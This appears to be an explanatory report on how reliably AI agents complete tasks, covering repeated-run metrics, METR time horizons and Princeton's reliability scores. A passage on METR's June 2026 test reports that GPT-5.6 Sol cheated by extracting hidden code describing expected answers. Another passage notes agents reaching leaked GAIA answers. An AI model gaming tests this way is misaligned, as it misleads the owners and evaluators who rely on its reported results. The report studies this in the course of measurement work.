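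A few results pass the threshold. One is from ShellBench, where agents chose the right restaurant in 98.3 percent of runs, although most of those runs still failed because the agents didn't name the files that supported the choice. The figure includes the weakest models in every harness. To choose correctly, the agents had to notice that one restaurant had closed for a private party, that another's free table was at the wrong branch, and that two guests had allergies.

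A clearer example comes from a robot test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for walking the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages in its way. Each model had ten scored attempts per task, so together they succeeded 90 times out of 90. Models that succeeded 95 percent of the time on average would get a perfect 90 only about 1 percent of the time.

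The same test shows that this reliability is limited to certain tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra also had perfect results on three other tasks, involving a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor, but it completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall. If its four perfect results account for 40 attempts, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60, or 35 percent. No model got any laundry into a washing machine. The robot crossed the warehouse without error but often couldn't pick up an object when it got there.

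Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts. The experimenters then gave the same model tools to adjust the speed of the arms and to send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all ten attempts. Ten successes are weak evidence of 95 percent reliability, but the improvement is hard to explain by luck alone, and it came from changes to the software around the model.

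Even a small language model, Qwen3-8B, was this consistent at the mechanical job of counting records in Serval's undisturbed ledger runs.

In all these successes, the goal was explicit, the agent had what it needed in its files or through its controls, and success depended on one kind of operation, such as choosing, walking or counting. In the robot tests, other software handled the parts the model would have done badly. For example, a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. Each model also had five practice runs per task to develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. Those instructions serve much the same purpose as OpenClaw's skills.

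Reliability dropped when a task added a second kind of demand, such as documenting a choice or grasping an object. This pattern is based on a handful of cases, some of which were noticed only by looking through the results afterwards. The restaurant choice, for example, is one part of one task. These cases don't show that agents will exceed 95 percent on every clearly specified job. Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that on the MacAgentBench tasks with ready-made skills, even though the benchmark's tasks have clear goals and mechanical grading.

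For the firm, the best candidates would be standard bills from familiar suppliers, which arrive as text in a fixed format and are handled by a written procedure. An agent might book those with very few errors but still be unreliable at reconciling the whole month, which also requires it to notice contradictions, treat unusual bills correctly and cite its evidence.

### The scores side by side

The table collects results for repeated runs. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.6's OSWorld score and GPT-4o's original τ-bench score for reference. Most rows cannot be compared because the tasks, graders and number of runs differ. GPT-4o's pass@1 on τ-bench in 2024 was almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's on ShellBench in 2026, but the tasks had become much harder.

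| Benchmark | Date | Model | k | Pass@1 | Pass^k | Comparable with other rows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, average of five harnesses | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 48.8% | Only with the other ShellBench row |
| ShellBench, Codex only | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 64.7% | 54.7% | Only with the other ShellBench row |
| MacAgentBench, OpenClaw | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 73.7% | 58.6% | No |
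| OSWorld | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | No |
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 24.0% | At most 24.0% | No |
| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 4, on all four variants | 96–98% | 92.4% | No (single questions, without tools) |
| τ-bench, shop tasks | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 8 | 61.2% | About 25% | No (obsolete model) |

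## How long a task can agents complete at 80 or 95 percent reliability?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon and more relevant to someone who wants to run an agent unattended. METR doesn't publish a 95 percent horizon, and any estimate of one depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

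### From human times to a curve

METR first collects tasks and times people on them. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its online page of measurements. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates its length.

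METR then runs each agent on each task, typically six or eight times, and human reviewers examine any run flagged for exploiting a loophole. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the formula as going from four to eight. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

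t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's first suite, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.81. With that slope, the curve predicts 36 percent success on tasks twice as long as the 50 percent horizon and 64 percent on tasks half as long.

These predictions are averages over many tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An 80 percent horizon therefore doesn't mean that every task of that length has an 80 percent chance of success. Like pass@1, it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails unpredictably from one that always fails the same tasks.

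A horizon isn't the time an agent can work alone, either. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR also counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, if each of the firm's 40 supplier accounts takes a bookkeeper 15 minutes, the month's work is 40 short tasks, not one ten-hour task. An agent with a 95 percent chance of getting each account right would get all 40 right in only about 13 percent of months.

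### Horizons at 50 and 80 percent

The table shows both horizons for five models. The GPT-5 and o3 figures are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR reports a noise-corrected 80 percent horizon that is 9 percent above the ordinary one. The table gives the ordinary horizon, calculated from the corrected figure.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | METR's task suite |
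|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | First |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | First |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | First |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | About 10 | Second |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 | Second |

The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. For the same model, GPT-5, the change of suite raised the 50 percent horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

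The 50 and 80 percent horizons have both grown fast. METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Counting only models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. On its measurements page, METR gives no doubling time for the 80 percent horizon but describes the two trends as very similar. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizon grew about twelvefold in little more than a year, doubling every four months or a little less. The 50 percent horizon grew at least sixteenfold. Both growth figures are rough because they compare only two models and mix results from two task suites.

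The table shows no sign that the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is closing. GPT-5 raised the best result by about a quarter at both levels, from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and from 20 to 25 minutes at 80 percent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon rose to about ten. Mythos Preview's ratio looks smaller, but its true 50 percent horizon could be well above 16 hours.

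The wide gap for Opus 4.6 may be partly an artefact of METR giving each model its own β, which lets the ratio vary between models. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR also tried a single β for all models, which forces them to share the same ratio, about five. Of the versions tested, this one best predicted groups of tasks left out of the fit. METR's data are therefore too thin to show whether the gap is widening or closing.

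### Three curves, three answers at 95 percent

METR's two figures for Claude Mythos Preview are enough to calculate a 95 percent horizon if we guess the shape of the curve. The table uses the logistic curve, the Weibull curve that Ord adopted in 2026, and his earlier model with a constant failure rate. The first two pass through both of METR's figures. The third has only one adjustable number, so it is set to match only the 16-hour figure. All values below the 80 percent row are calculated from METR's figures, not measured.

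| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 22 min | 71 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 2 min | 14 min |

Assuming a constant failure rate gives the most optimistic answer, but it already overestimates the 80 percent horizon by two hours. Calculating from the 80 percent figure instead would give a 95 percent horizon of 43 minutes.

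The 16-hour figure for the 50 percent horizon is a lower bound, and a higher value would raise the constant-rate estimate of the 95 percent horizon but lower the logistic estimate. If Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon is really 32 hours and its 80 percent horizon is still 3 hours 6 minutes, the constant-rate estimate doubles to 142 minutes. The logistic estimate falls from 29 minutes to 13, because the curve must be shallower to pass through both points.

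The result is just as sensitive to the 80 percent horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that horizon as 4 hours for Mythos Preview. With that figure and a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the logistic estimate of the 95 percent horizon rises to 51 minutes.

Even the 80 percent horizon is less independent than it appears, according to a note on the original paper's limitations that METR (2026) published in January. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. An agent that gets better at tasks where it succeeds 20 percent of the time can therefore end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, even if it does no worse on easy tasks.

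At 99 percent, he argued, the problem can't be solved without a much larger benchmark. Each band of task length would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, more than METR's whole suite contains, and far fewer than 1 percent of them could be broken or unfair. If 2 percent were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. The 95 percent horizon would also be zero if more than 5 percent of tasks were broken. He also wrote that work where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. On the logistic curve, Mythos Preview's 98 percent horizon is about ten minutes.

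### Failures on very short tasks

A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Each such failure greatly worsens the fit of a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower. This shortens the 80 percent horizon and lengthens the 50 percent horizon.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the agent strictly better, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The 95 percent horizon implied by these figures rises by an even larger factor, from about five minutes to more than 20. A few failures on short tasks can therefore determine the horizon at high reliability, which is what an owner most wants to know.

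These failures might deserve that much influence, since nobody should trust an agent to do two-minute jobs unattended if it occasionally fails them. But the logistic curve also lets them affect its predictions for long tasks, where they may have little relevance. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

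METR also found a mistake in its own method. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and generally raised the 80 percent horizons.

### Errors in the human times

The measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The factor is four when researchers estimated the length instead of timing someone.

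This noise tends to lower the 80 percent horizon, because overestimates and underestimates of task length don't cancel out. Suppose an agent almost always succeeds on half-hour tasks and usually fails on four-hour tasks. If METR labels a four-hour task as half an hour, the agent will probably fail it, which lowers its measured success rate on half-hour tasks. If METR labels a five-minute task as half an hour, the agent's success barely raises that rate, because it would probably have succeeded on a real half-hour task as well.

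Noise in the recorded task times tends to raise the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. The longest recorded times are probably the most overestimated, so an agent that completes those tasks gets too much credit.

METR estimated the size of both effects by deliberately adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to noise-free data. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50 percent horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80 percent horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The logistic curve's 95 percent horizon would double, from about five minutes to ten. METR warns against relying on the exact numbers because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes left the 50 percent horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

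*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found another error that works in the opposite direction. METR ignores attempts in which people failed, although a failed three-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than three hours. According to the METR author's note, these attempts are left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Including them raised agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. An error that makes every task look 30 percent shorter changes every model's horizon but not the rate at which horizons grow. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the error would vary with task length and could distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

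### Too few long tasks, and agents that cheat

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore greatly change a strong model's horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to improve a program's performance. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate. The model seems to do particularly well at that kind of work, but METR suspects the drop mainly reflects the noise in an estimate that depends on so few tasks.

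Cheating made one result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such runs, the 50 percent horizon came out anywhere from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary before publication.)

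The lower figure is the better guide for unattended work, because an owner who wants accounts reconciled gains nothing from an agent that only makes the reconciliation program report a match. The finding also means that measured horizons depend on how well METR's reviewers detect cheating, which gets harder as agents become more capable.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of leading models now doubles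 about every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours. If that is Astra's 50 percent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the 50 percent horizon is still about five times as long as the 80 percent horizon, Astra's 80 percent horizon would be close to eight hours. The logistic curve would put its 95 percent horizon at a little over an hour. These are guesses based on a secondhand figure, but they suggest how much shorter than the headline figure a task could need to be for Astra to complete it reliably.

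Models did worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report, which draws on MIT Technology Review, links the gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Developers can apply it far more easily to code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. Bookkeeping involves both kinds of work, since a program can confirm that the columns add up but not that an unusual bill is in the right account.

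METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50 and 80 percent. If the 95 percent horizon was 29 minutes in early 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach an eight-hour workday around the middle of 2027. The date would be early 2027 with a starting point of 71 minutes and late 2027 with one of 13 minutes, so the uncertainty about today's horizon shifts the date by less than a year. With the older doubling time of 196 days, the 29-minute horizon would reach eight hours around the middle of 2028. These dates apply to tasks like METR's, and they are too early if the 95 percent horizon grows more slowly than the 50 percent horizon.

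### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam used records that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He estimated the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

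Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of current models' time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. The benchmark-based estimates come from a rule of thumb that converts a general index of AI capability into a time horizon, not from direct measurement by METR. METR also times people who are new to the material, and by one estimate that Naam cites, an expert might work up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as three hours could then take a company's own researcher less than 20 minutes. That difference would explain a large part of the gap but not all of it, and Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

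OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large, but the success rates are still far below what unattended work requires.

A logistic curve fitted to each month's two rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough estimate of what happened at higher reliability levels. The 50 percent horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The October curve gives a 95 percent horizon of less than two minutes, but this estimate extends the curve far beyond the two rates it is based on, so a small error in either would change it considerably. Naam reached a similar conclusion using a different method, finding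 that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

If that pattern is real, the gap between the task lengths agents can complete at 50 and 80 percent reliability is widening in everyday research work, whatever METR's benchmark shows. The pattern could also arise because researchers give agents harder work as they see them improve, which would hold down the success rate on tasks of the same length.

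Reliability depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, compared with 35 percent for launching the training and 25 percent for writing code for the software that runs finished models. METR has found even larger differences between fields. The January note reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. Agents have since improved at visual computer use, but a horizon measured on programming tasks may still not apply to an agent that clicks through accounting software.

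## Is consistency improving as fast as average success?

METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, but neither measures how often an agent repeats a success. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured this directly and concluded, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that reliability has improved much more slowly than average success. A later study of agents that diagnose software failures found almost the reverse, since its stronger model improved mostly in consistency. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and the Princeton figures largely explain why.

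### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Their first benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. Each question has a single answer, which the agent must match exactly, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to the 26 of its 50 tasks that other researchers had verified as free of errors.

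Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions. They used GPT-4o to reword every instruction in five ways. In one test, tools failed with a probability of 20 percent, and in another, they returned data under different field names or in different formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record of the run for rule violations.

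### How the scores work

The study borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency measures whether repeated runs turn out alike, robustness measures whether the agent copes with changed conditions, predictability measures whether its confidence matches its results, and safety measures how much harm it could do by breaking rules.

The most important metric for unattended work is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores:

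(2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task the agent completes in 90 percent of runs scores 0.8², or 0.64. One it completes half the time scores 0, the minimum. One it always fails scores (−1)², or 1, the same as a task it always completes.

The consistency dimension also measures how similar the agent's actions are between runs and how steady its resource use is. To score resource use, the researchers divide the standard deviation of each quantity (such as cost or time) by its mean, average the results to get v, and calculate e^(−v). According to Princeton's *Provider* page on Google's models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.69 on GAIA, so its resource use typically varied by about 37 percent of the mean between runs of the same question.

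Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 60 percent when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

Predictability has two parts. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An agent that claims 80 percent confidence every time and succeeds 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its owner find the failures. The overall predictability score, called the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and it penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination. An agent that is 90 percent confident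 loses 0.01 on a success and 0.81 on a failure.

The researchers calculate safety by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1, so an agent that commits a medium violation in one task in ten scores 0.95. Overall reliability is the average of the other three dimensions.

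### What improved and what didn't

On Princeton's tracker, which has the latest scores, average success ranges from 16.7 percent for the weakest agent to 80.0 percent for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months, the researchers found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered more GAIA questions correctly than their predecessors but were no more reliable. The researchers suggest that reliability may have improved less on GAIA because its open-ended questions allow more ways to fail than τ-bench's structured requests.

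Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over both benchmarks. Consistency also varied a lot between the benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on one and 0.61 on the other, which is almost certainly GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this is because larger models can find more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more.

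Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, most models' consistency either rose steadily or fell steadily as the questions got harder. The researchers had thought it might be lowest on the middle level, since agents should usually pass the easy questions and usually fail the hard ones. Costs were harder to predict on the hard questions, partly because Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions on them.

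Agents coped better with technical faults than with reworded instructions. On average, the 15 agents on the tracker kept 97 percent of their normal success rate when tools failed, 95 percent when data formats changed, and 86 percent when the instruction was reworded. Rewording caused the largest drop for 13 of the 15. An owner might expect the opposite, since people barely notice a different phrasing but struggle when a system goes down.

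Rule violations became rarer. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules in 86 percent of tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke none in 97 percent. The rules required agents to verify the customer's identity, make only authorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, and resist attempts to get around the airline's policy. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in every model, which is a concern for firms that want agents to handle invoices.

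### Better calibrated, or just right more often?

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Some of that improvement may come from higher success rates rather than better self-knowledge. An agent that always claims to be certain has a calibration score equal to its success rate, so its score rises whenever it gets more tasks right.

Gemini 3.5 Flash fits this description closely. It succeeded on 79.2 percent of GAIA runs and 80.8 percent of τ-bench runs, with calibration scores of 0.79 and 0.81. Its discrimination scores were 0.57 and 0.52, little better than chance, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 for discrimination on GAIA. Someone who switched to the newer model would get many more correct answers but less help in finding the wrong ones.

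Other developers' models did better. GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.1 percent and a calibration score of 0.89, higher than it could have achieved by reporting complete confidence every time. Its discrimination was 0.74. The researchers also single out Claude models for good calibration on both benchmarks. Across models, discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models.

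### A score that counts steady failure as success

Suppose the first version of an agent fails every run of all ten tasks in a benchmark, the second succeeds in half its runs of each task, and the third always succeeds. Their outcome consistency scores are 1, 0 and 1. A trend line through these scores would be flat, even though the agent went from useless to able to work unattended.

The weakest agent on the tracker, which succeeds in 16.7 percent of runs, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Its score is high because it consistently fails most tasks. Long series that start with weak models will therefore tend to understate progress.

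Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to measure randomness separately from ability. Bookkeeping agent B's advantage over agent A is a good reason to measure outcome consistency, but a firm that wants to know whether its agent now dependably completes more accounts needs pass^k.

Other parts of the overall reliability score vary little. One of them, robustness, makes up a third of the score and was already at least 0.92 for 12 of the 15 agents, so it had almost no room to rise. Comparing the 63-point range in average success with the 0.18 range in overall reliability therefore exaggerates the lag.

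### Turning Princeton's scores into pass^k

Outcome consistency and average success together determine pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. If a is the average success rate, C is outcome consistency and each task has five runs:

pass^2 = a − (5/16)(1 − C)

For example, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs of a task has a success rate of 0.8 and an outcome consistency of 0.36. The formula gives 0.6, which matches the share of possible pairs of runs in which both succeed (six of ten).

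The table applies this to six agents on the tracker, with results averaged over both benchmarks. The last column gives the chance that a second run succeeds if the first one did. The last two columns are calculated from Princeton's published figures, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | Pass^2 | Second run also succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
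| Weakest on the tracker | 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 44% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.69 | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 62% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.81 | 73% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 75% | 94% |

By this measure, consistency has kept up with average success. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, average success on GAIA rose 27 points, from 52.5 to 79.2 percent, and pass^2 rose about 30, from 44 to 74 percent. On τ-bench, average success rose 9 points and pass^2 rose about 15. Even outcome consistency rose, from 0.73 to 0.84 on GAIA and from 0.66 to 0.86 on τ-bench.

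The pattern extends beyond Google, although Google's models may be the favourable case, given how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did on GAIA. For the four agents with the highest average success, pass^2 is 4 to 6 points below average success, compared with 6 to 14 points below for the other 11.

Two runs are a lenient test of consistency, and the gap between average success and success on every run would be wider for a job that repeats every month. None of these agents comes close to 95 percent on either measure.

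### An error in the formula and leaked answers

The first version of the study calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. Its formula divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at the same success rate, but applied a statistical correction to only one of them. For a task with four successes in five runs, the observed variance was 0.20 and the maximum was 0.16. The score was therefore 1 − 0.20/0.16, or −0.25, which the formula rounded up to zero. The same happened to every task with mixed results. A task with four successes should have scored 0.36.

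Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. The Princeton researchers say the general trend still holds. The old scores can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which appears to use the old formula, the most consistent of 13 agents had the same outcome in all five runs on 20 of the 26 tasks. The least consistent did so on eight, although it succeeded in 65.4 percent of runs.

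The researchers also found three ways agents could get at the answers to GAIA. A file with the correct answer sat in a directory that the agent could open. File paths contained GAIA's name, so agents could identify the benchmark. Agents also often went straight to a website that hosts it. The researchers removed the answers and the name and blocked the common hosting websites. They also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. An agent that finds the answers on some runs but not others looks inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability, so these repairs matter for the trend in consistency as well as for the averages.

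The rewording results also have a weakness, because one reader found reworded prompts that no longer meant the same thing as the original. An agent that correctly carries out the changed request is then marked wrong, which would make agents look more sensitive to phrasing than they are. This may not explain the differences between agents, whose prompt scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

### A narrow base

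Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover little of what people ask agents to do. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4 points of an agent's average success. They also used a single harness for each benchmark and plan to test others, including Claude Code and Codex. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench showed that the harness can matter a great deal.

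The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and they warn that this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best. The safety scores come from a language model judge, which can make mistakes.

In engineering, "reliability" means the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate this for an agent, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no fixed set of requests and no fixed environment. They describe their metrics as a working substitute and point out that software engineers also counted defects for years before they had formal models of reliability. The firm with 40 suppliers is in a better position than the researchers, since it knows roughly which bills will arrive each month and what a correct entry looks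 like.

### Would high accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can ignore consistency and pursue only accuracy if that accuracy is perfect, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Below that level, two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. The researchers say today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because benchmark designers keep writing harder tasks.

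Each side is partly right. Under the formula, outcome consistency for a given average is lowest when every task has the same success rate. An agent that averages 80 percent can therefore have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. Very high accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but the best agents on the tracker reach only 80 percent, where little can be inferred about consistency from accuracy alone.

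Two agents in the tracker have nearly the same average success but differ in consistency. One succeeds in 50.3 percent of runs with an outcome consistency of 0.55, and the other in 49.9 percent with 0.67. Their pass^2 scores are about 36 and 40 percent. This gap would grow with more runs, but it is small compared with the gap between either agent and one that averages 80 percent. At this level, an owner would gain more by switching to a model with a higher average than by choosing the more consistent of two models with the same average.

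A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that tries different approaches may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. The researchers agree and suggest that owners leave out any metric that doesn't suit their work.

### Finding the cause of an outage

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested agents on diagnosing failures in large websites, a job where consistency matters a great deal. These websites consist of many small programs (microservices) that call one another. When one fails, errors spread to others, and an engineer has to find where the trouble began. The researchers collected 90 such failures from eight public datasets. An agent gets the system's measurements and logs and has to name the faulty component. It succeeds if its first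 answer is right.

In one case, an online shop's inventory service stopped accepting connections. It logged no errors, but the shopping cart, which depends on it, logged hundreds of refused connections. An agent that was free to search the logs traced the refusals to the inventory service, while one that followed a fixed procedure never read the logs and identified the cart as the cause. Across all cases, harnesses that let the model decide where to look succeeded 65 to 77 percent of the time on three mid-priced models, compared with 16 to 53 percent for published agents with more prescribed steps.

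Bi and colleagues measured consistency by running GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger one, three times on every case. They did this in two harnesses, Codex and a simpler one in which the model writes database queries. The share of cases solved at least once (pass@3) was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not in others was 32–36 percent with Luna and 7–8 percent with Sol.

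Consistency improved faster than average success from Luna to Sol. Luna could already find most of the causes that Sol found, but not every time. Luna solved roughly half of the cases in all three runs, and Sol solved roughly four-fifths, an increase in pass^3 of at least 24 points. Average success rose by 16 points in the simpler harness, from 68.5 to 84.1 percent, and by 18 points in Codex, from 68.9 to 87.0 percent.

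Luna's average also varied more between passes than Sol's. Luna scored 62, 69 and 76 percent on its three passes over the cases in Codex, while Sol's scores stayed within about a point of each other. A firm that tested Luna once might have got a result 7 points above or below its three-pass average.

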